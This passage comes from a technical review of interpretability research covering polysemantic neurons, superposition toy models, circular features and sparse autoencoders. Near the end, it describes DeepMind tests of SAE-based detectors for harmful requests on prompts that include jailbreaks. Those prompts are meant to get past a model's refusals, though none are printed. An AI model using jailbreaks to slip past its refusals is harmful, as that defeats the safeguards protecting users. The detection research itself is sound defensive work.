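| 2 | 0.64 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| 16 | 0.73 | 0.69 |

A single well-chosen neuron does much better than a random one, so the explanations contain information. But 16 random neurons do better than the one the explanation describes, so much of what the layer represents about "days of the week" must be spread over neurons that nobody would label that way.

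A neuron can also respond to a concept without affecting how the model uses it. Huang and colleagues gave GPT-2 XL prompts such as "The year after 2023 is", replaced one neuron's activation with its value from a prompt about a different year, and checked whether the answer changed to match. They found no evidence that the neurons had the causal role implied by the explanations of those neurons.

### Changing the architecture to make neurons readable

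If features do not line up with neurons, one option is to change the network so that they do. Elhage and colleagues replaced the usual non-linear step inside each layer with the softmax linear unit, or SoLU:

SoLU(x) = x × softmax(x).

Softmax turns the activations into positive shares that add up to 1, with the largest activations getting most of the total. Multiplying each activation by its share leaves a lone large activation almost unchanged, so (4, 0, 0, 0) stays nearly the same. A pattern spread evenly over all four neurons shrinks, so (1, 1, 1, 1) becomes (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼). A feature with its own neuron therefore has an advantage over one spread across several.

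On its own, SoLU made a model perform like an ordinary one 30% to 50% smaller. Elhage and colleagues recovered the lost performance by adding a normalisation step after SoLU, which rescales each vector to a standard size. They then trained SoLU models and ordinary models with 1 to 64 layers. For each model, evaluators spent a minute or two on each of 60 neurons without knowing which kind of model the neurons came from. They marked a neuron as readable if one rule explained at least 80% of its strongest activations.

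In models of up to 40 layers, SoLU raised the share of readable neurons from about 35% to about 60%. The benefit shrank only in the 64-layer model, which has 50 billion parameters. There, 42% of neurons were readable with SoLU and 33% without. Each group had only 60 neurons, so the difference is about five neurons. Elhage and colleagues don't know why the benefit shrank. Neurons in the largest model may represent more sophisticated concepts that take longer than two minutes to recognise.

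As a side effect, the normalisation step restored the spread-out patterns that SoLU had shrunk, because it turns (0.2, 0, 0.2, 0) and (2, 0, 2, 0) into the same vector. One of the researchers sorted about a thousand examples for a neuron that appeared to respond to "left" and "right". After normalisation, many more of the weak activations had nothing to do with either word. The other features were still in the model, at activation levels that someone studying the neuron would probably ignore.

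Elhage and colleagues later added a note that they had become more pessimistic about their measure, because a neuron with one meaning at high activation may have others at low activation. The evaluators saw only large activations, which SoLU encourages to have a single meaning, so the result for models of up to 40 layers is a somewhat weak check of whether a neuron has one meaning. The hidden features also fit the superposition hypothesis, since performance recovered once the model could again store features across several neurons.

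### Does size make neurons harder to read?

Polysemantic neurons also occur in very small networks. Anthropic's researchers trained digit classifiers on MNIST with one to three layers of 16 to 64 neurons, and found that the hidden neurons "appear inscrutable". They had expected these networks to be easier to understand than language models, but eventually gave up on them and studied language models instead. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* cites a 2020 study of a small language model in which each neuron had 3.6 identifiable patterns on average.

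Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022), in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, show that networks of the same size can be equally accurate but have very different numbers of single-meaning neurons. They compressed 512 artificial features into 64 numbers and trained small networks with 1,024 neurons to recover them. For each neuron, they divided its response to the feature that activated it most by the sum of its responses to all features, so a neuron with exactly one meaning gets a ratio of 1. Changing only the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, was enough to produce the difference. In one network, 503 of the 512 features each had exactly one neuron that responded only to that feature. Adding neurons to the layer increased the number of single-meaning neurons, so a larger network can be easier to interpret.

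The largest human test of image networks found that neurons were no easier to interpret in larger networks. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) compared nine networks with 6.8 million to 89 million parameters. Participants saw images that activated a neuron strongly and images that activated it weakly, then chose which of two new images would activate it more. With natural photographs as examples, they chose correctly about 80% of the time for every network, compared with 50% for guessing. None of the newer networks was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1). Pre-training on 400 million images instead of about one million made no practical difference.

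The 80% figure comes from the easiest version of the task, in which the two new images were the most and least activating in ImageNet. Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the test on two networks with slightly less extreme images, from the 99th percentile of activations. Accuracy dropped sharply, and it was close to chance when the examples were synthesised images. People had learned to recognise what activated a neuron most strongly, but knew much less about how it responded to other images.

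For language models, the evidence on size is mixed. Atkinson and Feucht report that scores from GPT-4's method "plummet" as the explained model grows, and OpenAI suggests that later layers may be harder to explain. But in the SoLU experiment, the readable share of neurons in the ordinary models was about the same at 1 layer as at 64. The GPT-4 scores test predictions across whole passages, whereas the SoLU experiment relied on a quick impression of the top examples. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) studied seven language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and found that larger models used fewer neurons per feature on average, though not for every feature. Early layers mixed many features across neurons, while middle layers had some neurons that seemed dedicated to a single property of the text.

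A network's size may make its neurons harder to explain automatically, but it did not make them polysemantic. The main failure was relying on the examples that activate a neuron most strongly, which can't rule out a second meaning in a network of any size. The curve detectors have held up better because researchers also tested them in several other ways.

### The case for neurons today

Newer methods no longer assume that a neuron has one meaning. *NeuronScope* (2026) splits a neuron's description into several independent conditions. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) starts from a neuron's weights instead of the examples that activate it most, and often produces more specific descriptions. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (Haider and Rizwan, 2025) found that different concepts tend to activate the same neuron at different strengths, with little overlap, much like the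 "diplomacy" neuron. Changing the neuron's activation only within one range altered the target concept and did less damage to the others than switching the neuron off.

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives a stronger defence of neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues asked how many neurons the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 needs to choose between "is" and "are". To test a set of neurons, they held all the others at their average activations and measured how much of the model's preference for the correct verb remained. Suppose the full model scores "are" 6 points above "is", and the gap is 0 when every neuron is held at its average. A set that preserves a gap of 5.4 then has a faithfulness of 0.9.

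The model has about 459,000 neurons, but about 200 were enough for almost perfect faithfulness, even counting a neuron again for each word position at which it mattered. Sparse autoencoders, the usual proposed remedy for polysemantic neurons, needed a similar number of features. Earlier comparisons had made neurons look much worse because they used each layer's output, which mixes the neurons' contributions together. Using the neurons themselves made the required sets about 100 times smaller. Arora and colleagues also replaced integrated gradients, under which neurons had done slightly worse than autoencoder features, with a method that treats the network's non-linear steps as fixed multipliers for each input.

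They then traced how the model answers a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The method selected 257 neurons, and the researchers picked 23 with meaningful automatic descriptions and sorted them into six groups, including "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states. Adjusting one neuron in the "say a capital" group changed the top answer from the capital to the state in most of the 50 questions tested. Unlike Huang and colleagues' result for GPT-2 XL, this is direct evidence that a single neuron can have the causal role its description suggests.

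These results do not show that neurons have single meanings, because a task can depend on only 200 neurons even if each of them does something unrelated in other texts. The 23 neurons with clear descriptions were less than a tenth of those selected, and Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. Their follow-up, *ADAG* (2026), automatically describes groups of neurons, separately describing what activates them and what they contribute to the output. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) also works with small groups of neurons, in Llama 3.1. Each group is necessary and sufficient for the model's predictions at particular points in a text.

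## Where do toy models of superposition depart from real activations?

The leading explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has dimensions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) showed that small networks trained on artificial data store features this way, and how they arrange them. The basic effect has held up well. The arrangement is less likely to carry over to real models, because it depends on how often features occur together, and in most of the experiments features occurred together only by chance.

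### Features as directions

The toy model assumes the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a network represents each feature as a direction in activation space. A layer's activation vector is then the sum of the directions of the features present, each multiplied by the feature's strength. If (1, 0) stands for "written in French" and (0, 1) for "about music", then (0.9, 0.2) represents a text that is clearly French and slightly about music. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a weak version of the hypothesis, in which some concepts are represented as directions, from a strong version, in which all of them are. The strong version has known counterexamples, but superposition requires only the weak one.

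A space with 100 dimensions has room for only 100 directions at right angles to one another. But if small overlaps are acceptable, the number of directions that fit grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. The overlaps cause interference, meaning that reading off one feature also picks up a little of every active feature that overlaps with it. Interference is rare when few features are active at once.

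Neurons can be polysemantic without superposition. If two features have directions at right angles, each aligned with one neuron, rotating both directions by 45 degrees makes each neuron respond to both features, but the directions still don't overlap. Shi and colleagues also describe a study in which neurons came to represent several features by chance because of their random initial weights, even though the layer had enough dimensions to give each feature its own.

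### The model and its assumptions

The input x is a list of n feature strengths. A matrix W compresses it to m numbers, with m smaller than n, and the same matrix turned on its side expands it again:

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b).

Column Wᵢ of the matrix is the direction assigned to feature i. The constants b can be negative, which removes small amounts of interference. Training adjusts W and b to minimise

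L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²,

where the importance Iᵢ sets how much an error on feature i costs. Each feature is zero with probability S and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1.

In one experiment, Elhage and colleagues used 20 features and 5 dimensions, with each feature 30% less important than the one before. When every feature was always active, the network gave each of the five most important features its own dimension and dropped the rest. As features became rarer, it stored more of them in overlapping directions, starting with the less important ones, but a version without the ReLU never did this.

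The ReLU matters because it makes some interference free. Suppose that only feature j is active, at full strength, and b is zero. The error this causes on another feature i is then

Iᵢ ReLU(Wᵢ · Wⱼ)².

If the two directions point away from each other, their dot product is negative and the ReLU sets it to zero. Without the ReLU, the penalty is Iᵢ(Wᵢ · Wⱼ)², so any overlap increases the loss.

In the toy model, the researchers choose the features, so they know them in advance. Each feature is sparse, meaning it is usually zero, and one-dimensional, meaning it has a single strength and a single direction. In most of the experiments, features are also independent, so the presence of one gives no information about the others. The assumptions that features are independent and one-dimensional fit real activations worst.

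### Two features in one dimension

The smallest interesting case has two features and one hidden dimension. Take W = (1, −1) and b = 0. The hidden number is x₁ − x₂, and the output is

(ReLU(x₁ − x₂), ReLU(x₂ − x₁)).

The model encodes the input (1, 0) as a hidden value of 1 and (0, 1) as −1, and it reconstructs both correctly. But it encodes (1, 1) as 0 and reconstructs it as (0, 0), the same output it gives for an input with no active features.

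Suppose each of two features is active in 5% of inputs, always with strength 1. If they are independent, they collide in 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of inputs. If they always appear together, they collide in 5% of inputs, which is every time either one appears.

The alternative is to place both features in the same direction, with W = (1/√2, 1/√2). Both outputs are then the average of the two inputs, so (1, 1) comes back exactly and (1, 0) comes back as (0.5, 0.5). The table gives the average squared error per input when both features are equally important.

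| Layout | W | Independent features | Features always together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite directions | (1, −1) | 0.005 | 0.10 |
| Same direction | (1/√2, 1/√2) | 0.0475 | 0 |
| Second feature dropped | (1, 0) | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The layout with the lowest error for sparse, independent features has the highest error when the features are correlated. Even for independent features, the same-direction layout has the lowest error once each feature is active more than a third of the time. Tom McGrath of DeepMind solved the two-feature model exactly in a comment published with the original work, and found a similar regime.

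The zero in the table also requires the two features to have equal strengths. If their strengths are 0.9 and 0.3, both come back as 0.6.

Shi and colleagues use the opposite-direction layout to argue that a low linear probe score does not show that a network has failed to store a feature. A linear probe estimates a feature as a weighted sum of the activations. In this layout, the best possible probe accounts for only half of each feature's variance, however rare the features are, while the ReLU output accounts for about 95% when each feature is active 5% of the time.

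### Opposed pairs, triangles and pentagons

To describe larger layouts, Elhage and colleagues calculated what fraction of a dimension each feature gets:

Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ(Ŵᵢ · Wⱼ)²,

where Ŵᵢ is Wᵢ rescaled to length 1. A feature at right angles to all the others gets 1. In an opposed pair, each gets 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2. If three features in a plane point 120 degrees apart, each overlaps the other two by −1/2 and gets 1/(1 + 1/4 + 1/4) = 2/3.

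"Toy Models of Superposition" trained networks with 30 hidden dimensions on 400 features that were independent, equally rare and equally important. It measured each feature's dimensionality, D, which is the fraction of a hidden dimension the feature gets. The values of D clustered at a few fractions matching regular shapes: 3/4 for a tetrahedron, 2/3 for a triangle, 1/2 for an opposed pair and 2/5 for a pentagon. Opposed pairs were the best solution over a wide range of sparsity.

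The shapes are regular because the toy model treats all features alike. Training then resembles the physics problem in which identical charges on a sphere repel one another until they are evenly spread. Some shapes work well because the ReLU sets negative overlaps to zero. In a triangle all overlaps are negative, so any feature that is active alone is recovered exactly. Neighbours in a pentagon are 72 degrees apart and overlap by about 0.31, which the network has to remove with a negative bias.

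Elhage and colleagues also trained networks on features that were not independent. When features always appeared together, the networks put them at right angles if there were enough dimensions, and side by side if there weren't. With even fewer dimensions available, the networks merged them into one direction representing their average. Features that never appeared together ended up opposite each other. With three correlated pairs in two dimensions, all six features had separate directions when they were active less than about 5% of the time, and all three pairs had merged by the time that figure reached about 25%.

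The original work had already shown that correlation between features changes their layout, but the correlations it used were unrealistic. Its features came in a few separate groups. Features in a group switched on together but had unrelated strengths, so merging them always lost information. In text, by contrast, a word is correlated to varying degrees with thousands of others.

*Toy Models of Superposition* says that some of the structure it found seemed "too elegant to be true" and that there was a good chance it was at least partly peculiar to the toy model. The paper expects superposition itself, and the mixture of single-meaning and polysemantic neurons, to generalise. It describes the geometry as "much more uncertain", along with the training results, in which features jumped abruptly from one shape to another.

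Teams at DeepMind, OpenAI and Redwood Research reproduced many of the basic toy-model results. But Redwood found that the conditions under which features share dimensions looked quite different with other activation functions. Shi and colleagues describe a related model with a quadratic objective, in which features formed one large overlapping block instead of many small shapes. The shapes therefore vary even between toy models.

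### Circles in language models

*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud et al., 2024) searches language models for features that need more than one dimension. Any pair of one-dimensional features can look like a single two-dimensional one, so the paper calls a feature irreducible only if no rotation or shift splits it into two independent parts, or into parts that never occur together. A city's location splits into latitude and longitude, and a dog's breed splits into one feature per breed. A position on a circle does not split in either way, because knowing one coordinate leaves only two possible values for the other.

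Researchers started from the directions that sparse autoencoders had learned in GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B. They grouped directions that pointed in similar ways, then rebuilt the activations from one group at a time. In GPT-2, separate groups arranged the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century in circles, in the right order. Mistral had circles for days and months. Automatic tests of irreducibility ranked GPT-2's circles for days, months and years 9th, 28th and 15th among 1,000 groups.

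The toy model with independent features can't explain why the days of the week appear in order around a circle, although seven points spaced this way look like one of its regular polygons. If all features are interchangeable, Tuesday is no more likely to be next to Monday than Friday is.

A circle might also be a by-product that the model never uses. Engels and colleagues therefore tested three models on prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and on a similar task with months.

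| Model | Weekday questions right (of 49) | Month questions right (of 144) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |

GPT-2 had a circle but did about as well as guessing, so a model can have a circle without being able to calculate with it. In the two larger models, the researchers found the plane in which the starting day or month lay on a circle. They moved the point to a different day or month and set the rest of the activation vector to its average over all prompts. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole vector with one from a prompt about the new day or month.

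They also moved the point inside and outside the circle in Mistral, and the model's answer depended mainly on the angle. Phrases such as "very late on Monday" fell between Monday and Tuesday. This is good evidence that Mistral treats the day as a position on a circle in this task rather than as one of seven unrelated features.

It's less clear how common such features are. Engels and colleagues found few others that they could interpret, and they do not know whether circles are rare, whether their method misses some, or whether most multi-dimensional features have more than two dimensions. Shi and colleagues cite later evidence that some quantities lie along curved surfaces in language models, but give no estimate of how many do.

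These findings are a reason to revise the superposition hypothesis but not to abandon it. In the version Engels and colleagues propose, an activation vector is still a sum of many sparse, nearly perpendicular features, but each feature may span a few dimensions instead of one.

### How correlated words change the layout

*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) keeps the toy model but changes the data. The features are the 10,000 most frequent words in a collection of Wikipedia text, excluding words such as "the" and "of". Each input covers 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs, marking each word 1 if it appears there and 0 if it doesn't. The features are still sparse and known in advance, but their correlations now come from about 1.6 million passages of real text.

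With this data, interference can be useful. Passages that contain "December" often contain "Christmas" too, so if the two directions overlap positively, "December" helps the network reconstruct "Christmas". "Beatles" is a more extreme case. The network barely recovered it when it was the only active word, but accounted for more than half of its variance in real passages. The surrounding words improved the reconstruction in 81% of the passages containing "Beatles". When similar words appeared without it, the ReLU and a negative constant prevented most false positives.

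The layout changed with the number of hidden dimensions. In a network with 1,000, the months formed a circle in calendar order, and "Christmas" and "summer" were near the months they tend to appear with. With only 200, words clustered by type, such as verbs, names and sports. These clusters faded at 800 dimensions but returned when the researchers added weight decay, which penalizes large weights.

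Weight decay has this effect because the two strategies need different sums of squared weights. Using the ReLU to filter out interference requires each stored word to have a direction of length about 1, so the sum is roughly the number of words. A layout that relies on correlations needs a sum of only about the number of dimensions. For 10,000 words in 200 dimensions, the sums are about 10,000 and 200. Developers usually train language models with weight decay, which may help explain why earlier studies found related features clustered in these models.

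In a smaller experiment, Prieto and colleagues used 12 artificial features whose correlations formed a ring, like those of the months. With fewer than six hidden dimensions, the network arranged the features in a ring. With six to ten, it used opposed pairs, as in the original toy model, and with 12, each feature had its own dimension. Opposed pairs can therefore occur with correlated features too, if the network has enough hidden dimensions.

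The original mechanism, filtering, also remained important for real text. In the network with 800 dimensions, Prieto and colleagues counted the words for which a decoder could account for at least half of the variance. A weighted sum was enough for the 522 most frequent, but the other 4,073 needed a non-linear step. By this count, almost nine in ten of the words that the network stored in superposition still needed filtering.

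This is still a toy model. It has one hidden layer, reproduces its input instead of predicting text, and treats single words as features. Its circles and clusters resemble those in language models but may have a different cause.

Prieto and colleagues also show that such shapes can arise because a network needs coordinates for its task. They trained a network to give the direction from one American city to another, using each pair of cities only once so that no two cities were correlated. Weighted sums of the network's activations still recovered the coordinates of cities that weren't used to fit the weights, and plotting those coordinates produced a map. When the researchers kept only the two activation directions that represented the coordinates, accuracy fell from 98% to 93%. When they removed only those two directions, it fell to 22%.

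The rings that days and months form in language models could come from word statistics, from the model's use of the ring in calculation, or from both. Wikipedia's word counts are enough to produce a ring of months, and experiments on Mistral show that the model calculates with the angle around the ring. Prieto and colleagues leave separating the two explanations in large models to future work.

### Which conclusions needed the assumptions

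The regular shapes may be partly an artefact of the small setting. The full range appeared when features were independent, equally rare and equally important, and a related model with a different objective formed one large block instead. But opposed pairs also appeared with Prieto and colleagues' correlated features, so the shapes do not depend entirely on independence. It is still uncertain whether any of them occur in language models. Several other conclusions depend less on these artificial conditions.

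*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) gives conditions under which the same formula's output shows exactly which features are on, when each feature is either on or off. With n independent features, suitable directions and d dimensions, the number of features active at once can grow in proportion to d/log n. A second theorem drops independence and covers every combination of active features, up to a limit that grows like √d. For a million features in 10,000 dimensions, d/log n is about 700 and √d is 100, although the theorems leave constant factors open. Superposition therefore does not require independent features, though independence increases the number that can be active at once.

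Both theorems assume that the directions are well spread out, either at random or as evenly as possible. They apply to correlated features, but not to the clustered layouts that training on correlated features can produce.

Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, instead allow any layout but assume uncorrelated features. If two networks store the same 1,000 features in 100 dimensions, each in its own random layout, two standard measures of similarity between networks give a score of only about 0.09. Two networks that share fewer features can score higher if they compress their features less. In trained vision and language models, Liu and colleagues found greater similarity when they compared features recovered by sparse autoencoders than when they compared raw activations. This would be expected under superposition, but it is indirect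 evidence and depends on how well the autoencoders recover the features.

The toy model also accounts for much of what researchers see in single neurons. Elhage and colleagues trained a version with 40 neurons to compute the absolute values of 100 features. As the features became rarer, neurons went from having one meaning to having several, and at intermediate levels both kinds occurred in the same network. Many neurons had a large weight for one feature and small weights for others, so their strongest activations would show only the main feature. Neurons in real language models, such as the "diplomacy" neuron, behave in the same way. None of this requires regular shapes. But researchers already knew most of these facts about neurons, so the agreement is weaker support than a successful prediction would be. Elhage and colleagues also predicted that mixture-of-experts models, which use only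 some of their neurons for each token, should have less superposition. Shi and colleagues found no direct test of this.

Some evidence also links superposition to adversarial examples. In the toy model, vulnerability to them more than tripled as superposition formed, because an attacker could push many overlapping features slightly in the same harmful direction. Shi and colleagues describe a later experiment on artificial data in which attacks stopped working once every feature had its own dimension. The evidence from ordinary deep networks is less direct. One study found signs that adversarial training reduces superposition, while another found that such training can increase the number of features in use.

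The claim that networks compute with more features than they have neurons, rather than just storing them, is the most sensitive to experimental details. Shi and colleagues recount a series of studies of a 50-neuron network that seemed to apply a ReLU to 100 separate features. A follow-up traced the apparent success to a design flaw that slightly mixed the features in the target output, and the advantage disappeared without the mixing. In a third study, a network trained on the corrected task with the usual squared error handled half of the features and ignored the others. It spread its neurons over all 100 only when the researchers used a loss that penalized large errors more heavily.

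The assumption that features are one-dimensional affects interpretability tools most directly. Engels and colleagues argue that a sparse autoencoder will tend to cover a circle with many similar directions, because using one direction at a time incurs a smaller sparsity penalty than combining two. The days of the week then appear as separate features, and someone reading the list of features would not see the circle the model uses in its calculations.

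## Did sparse autoencoders carry over from a one-layer model to production models?

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are networks trained on a layer's activations to try to recover its features. If the layer stores those features as overlapping directions, reading its neurons one at a time will not recover them. Between October 2023 and June 2024, researchers went from training SAEs on a one-layer transformer to training them on Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4, and many of the directions they found were readable in the large models too. SAEs have done worse in tests of practical use, where simpler methods usually matched or beat them. Model size explains part of this disappointment, but most of it probably comes from the early tests, which measured how readable the directions were and not whether they helped with any task.

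### How a sparse autoencoder works

Anthropic's interpretability team first tried to train models whose neurons would each have a single meaning. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) explains why the team gave this up, using an imaginary model with one neuron that is either on or off. The model reads text with four equally common features, each followed by a different word. If the neuron fires only for the first feature, the model predicts the next word with certainty after that feature and guesses among three words after the others. The average loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires for the first two features, the model always guesses between two words, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favours the neuron with two meanings, even without superposition. The team decided to leave the model's training unchanged and look for interpretable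 directions in its activations afterwards.

An SAE does this with two layers. The encoder turns an activation vector x into a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero, and the decoder tries to rebuild x from the list. Researchers often call the entries latents, to distinguish them from the features that the model may really use. The value of latent i is

fᵢ(x) = ReLU(wᵢ · x + bᵢ),

where training sets the weights wᵢ and the constant bᵢ. Each latent also has a direction dᵢ of length 1 in activation space. The decoder multiplies each direction by its latent's value and adds up the results, along with a constant vector b:

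x̂ = b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x)dᵢ.

The directions together form the dictionary. Training minimises

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x).

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, and λ sets how much it counts.

In a small example, the activation vector is (3, 4), the dictionary directions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), λ is 0.1 and all constants are zero. If the encoder's weights are (1, −1), (−2, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), the three sums are −1, −2 and 5, and the ReLU turns them into 0, 0 and 5. The decoder then returns 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4), with a penalty of 0.1 × 5 = 0.5. An encoder that gave 3, 4 and 0 would also rebuild the vector exactly, but its penalty would be 0.1 × (3 + 4) = 0.7, so the loss is lower with one active latent than with two.

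The penalty also makthe SAE understate how strongly its latents are active. Lowering the third latent from 5 to 4.95 adds 0.0025 to the error but reduces the penalty by 0.005. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) avoids this with TopK, which drops the penalty, keeps the k largest latents and sets the others to zero.

Neither version of the loss depends on whether a direction means anything to a person or affects the model's output. Bricken and colleagues hoped that sparsity would be enough to produce meaningful directions. They also chose a fairly weak method because a more powerful algorithm might extract features that the model itself cannot access.

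### From 512 neurons to GPT-4

Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on 8 billion activation vectors from a transformer with a single layer of 512 neurons, and studied one dictionary of 4,096 latents in detail. *Towards Monosemanticity* reports latents that respond to DNA sequences, legal language, HTTP requests and Hebrew text. One of the model's neurons, by contrast, responded to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

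Nobody knew whether sparse autoencoders would work on a large model. About eight months after the one-layer work, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) tried them on Claude 3 Sonnet, which Anthropic was selling at the time. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI followed with GPT-4. The main engineering obstacle was dead latents, which stop firing during training and waste space in the dictionary.

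| Model | Source of the activations | Latents in the dictionary | Dead latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-layer transformer | Its 512 neurons | 512 to 131,072 | Reset during training |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | Middle layer | 1.0, 4.2 and 33.6 million | 2%, 35% and 65% |
| GPT-4 | Five-sixths of the way through | 16 million | 7% |

Gao and colleagues kept more latents alive by initializing the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and adding a loss term that trains dead latents to reconstruct the remaining error. Their dictionary had about 15 million working latents, compared with about 12 million in the largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet, which had about twice as many latents in total.

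The latents from Claude 3 Sonnet were often more abstract than those from the one-layer model. One fired on descriptions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and on pictures of it, although Templeton and colleagues had trained the SAE only on text. Another fired on many kinds of programming error, from misspelled variable names to division by zero, but not on spelling mistakes in ordinary English. A third fired on functions that add numbers, including those that only call another function to do the addition.

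Amplifying these latents changed the model's behaviour in the expected way. When Templeton and colleagues held the bridge latent at ten times its usual maximum, the model described itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. Forcing on the error latent made it report an error in correct code, and forcing on the addition latent made it give 3 as the output of a function that multiplies 1 by 2.

Those examples had unusually clear meanings, so Templeton and colleagues also tested 100 random latents and 100 random neurons. Claude 3 Opus explained each one and predicted its activations from the explanation. Its predictions were significantly more accurate for the latents. For 82% of the latents they checked, no neuron in the earlier layers correlated above 0.3 with the latent, so the SAE was not just reproducing individual neurons.

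The steering results are stronger evidence than the explanations. SAE training doesn't use the model's output, so it didn't guarantee that a latent that fires on bridges would also make the model talk about bridges. The experiment set the latent to ten times its usual maximum, though, which is far outside the range in which the model normally works. The result shows that the direction can push the model towards a topic, but it is weaker evidence of what the latent does in ordinary text.

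### What the dictionaries missed

Gao and colleagues tested their SAE by replacing GPT-4's real activations with the SAE's reconstructions. GPT-4 then predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10% of its compute. The same SAE scored 98.2% on an older measure, which compares the damage done by the SAE with the damage done by setting all the activations to zero. Zeroing them does so much damage that almost any reconstruction looks good by comparison. If a model's loss is 2.0 normally, 12.0 with the activations zeroed and 2.18 with the SAE, the SAE has recovered 98.2% of the difference, but a rise of 0.18 can be the gap between a good language model and one trained with much less compute.

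Rare concepts were the most likely to be missing. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60% of them in their largest dictionary. Across chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, a concept tended to get its own latent once its frequency reached about one divided by the number of working latents. By this rule, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens needs a dictionary with about a billion working latents. An SAE can still represent a missing concept by combining other latents. Latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" together pick out New York City, but someone searching the dictionary for a New York City latent would not find one.

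Gao and colleagues trained SAEs on models of increasing size that shared GPT-4's design. When the number of active latents was held constant, SAEs for the larger models needed more latents in total to reach the same error, and adding latents reduced the error more slowly. Many of the activations they sampled at random, especially from GPT-4, did not yet fit a single meaning.

Enlarging a dictionary also causes *feature splitting*, in which one latent becomes several more specific ones. Of the three dictionaries trained on Claude 3 Sonnet, the smallest had one latent for San Francisco, the middle one had two, and the largest had eleven. This may be harmless if the eleven are real subdivisions of the topic, but it makes the list of "features" depend on the chosen dictionary size, and reconstruction error can't be used to decide when to stop enlarging it. Gao and colleagues point out that an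 infinitely large dictionary could give every possible activation its own latent, which would reduce the error to zero without explaining anything.

*Feature absorption* is more troublesome because it leaves gaps in a latent that looks reliable. Suppose a model represents "a country" as (1, 0) and "France" as (0, 1). Text about France always involves a country, so its activation is (1, 1). An SAE with one latent for each feature would set both latents to 1, for a total of 2. It can lower this total by pointing the France latent along (1, 1)/√2. That latent can then reconstruct the vector exactly on its own, with a value of √2, or about 1.41. The encoder gives the country latent the weights (1, −1), which keep it at 1 for other countries and at 0 for France. The France latent has then absorbed part of the country feature. Someone inspecting the country latent's top examples would see Spain,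 Peru and Japan, and have no reason to suspect that it never fires on France.

### Comparisons with linear probes

Such gaps matter most when someone wants to use a latent as a detector. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*, which tested whether SAEs could help recognise harmful requests. They compared SAEs with a linear probe fitted to the raw activations from labelled examples.

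Smith and colleagues used a 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 and a training set of about 4,000 harmful and harmless prompts. Some harmful prompts included jailbreaks, which are texts meant to get past a model's refusals. Some harmless prompts quoted a harmful request but asked only how many words it contained. The final test had 3,850 prompts from other collections, with jailbreaks and disguises that were not in the training set. They expected SAEs to have an advantage on this test, since a detector built from a few clear concepts should be less likely to rely on accidental patterns in the training prompts.

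The linear probe scored 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts. The score is the chance that a random harmful prompt gets a higher rating than a random harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5. No single latent separated even the training prompts well. A combination of about 20 latents did, and it also worked on new prompts of the same kind, but it did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones. Training the SAE further on conversations closed only about half the gap.

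Part of the problem was that the SAE lost information. When Smith and colleagues fitted a linear probe to the SAE's reconstructions instead of the original activations, its score was almost unchanged on familiar prompts but fell by 0.04 to 0.05 on unfamiliar ones. The problem may also be that "harmful intent" is not a simple combination of a few concepts, or that accidental patterns have latents just as clear as those for the real signal. After seeing the results, the researchers were no longer sure that even a perfect SAE should beat a linear probe at this task.

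Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found much the same on 113 datasets in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, which makes it less likely that the single task was just a poor match for the method. The tasks included predicting whether a headline had appeared on a front page, whether a sentence was grammatical and whether an athlete played basketball. For each dataset, they picked the 16 or 128 latents whose average values differed most between the two answers and fitted a classifier to them.

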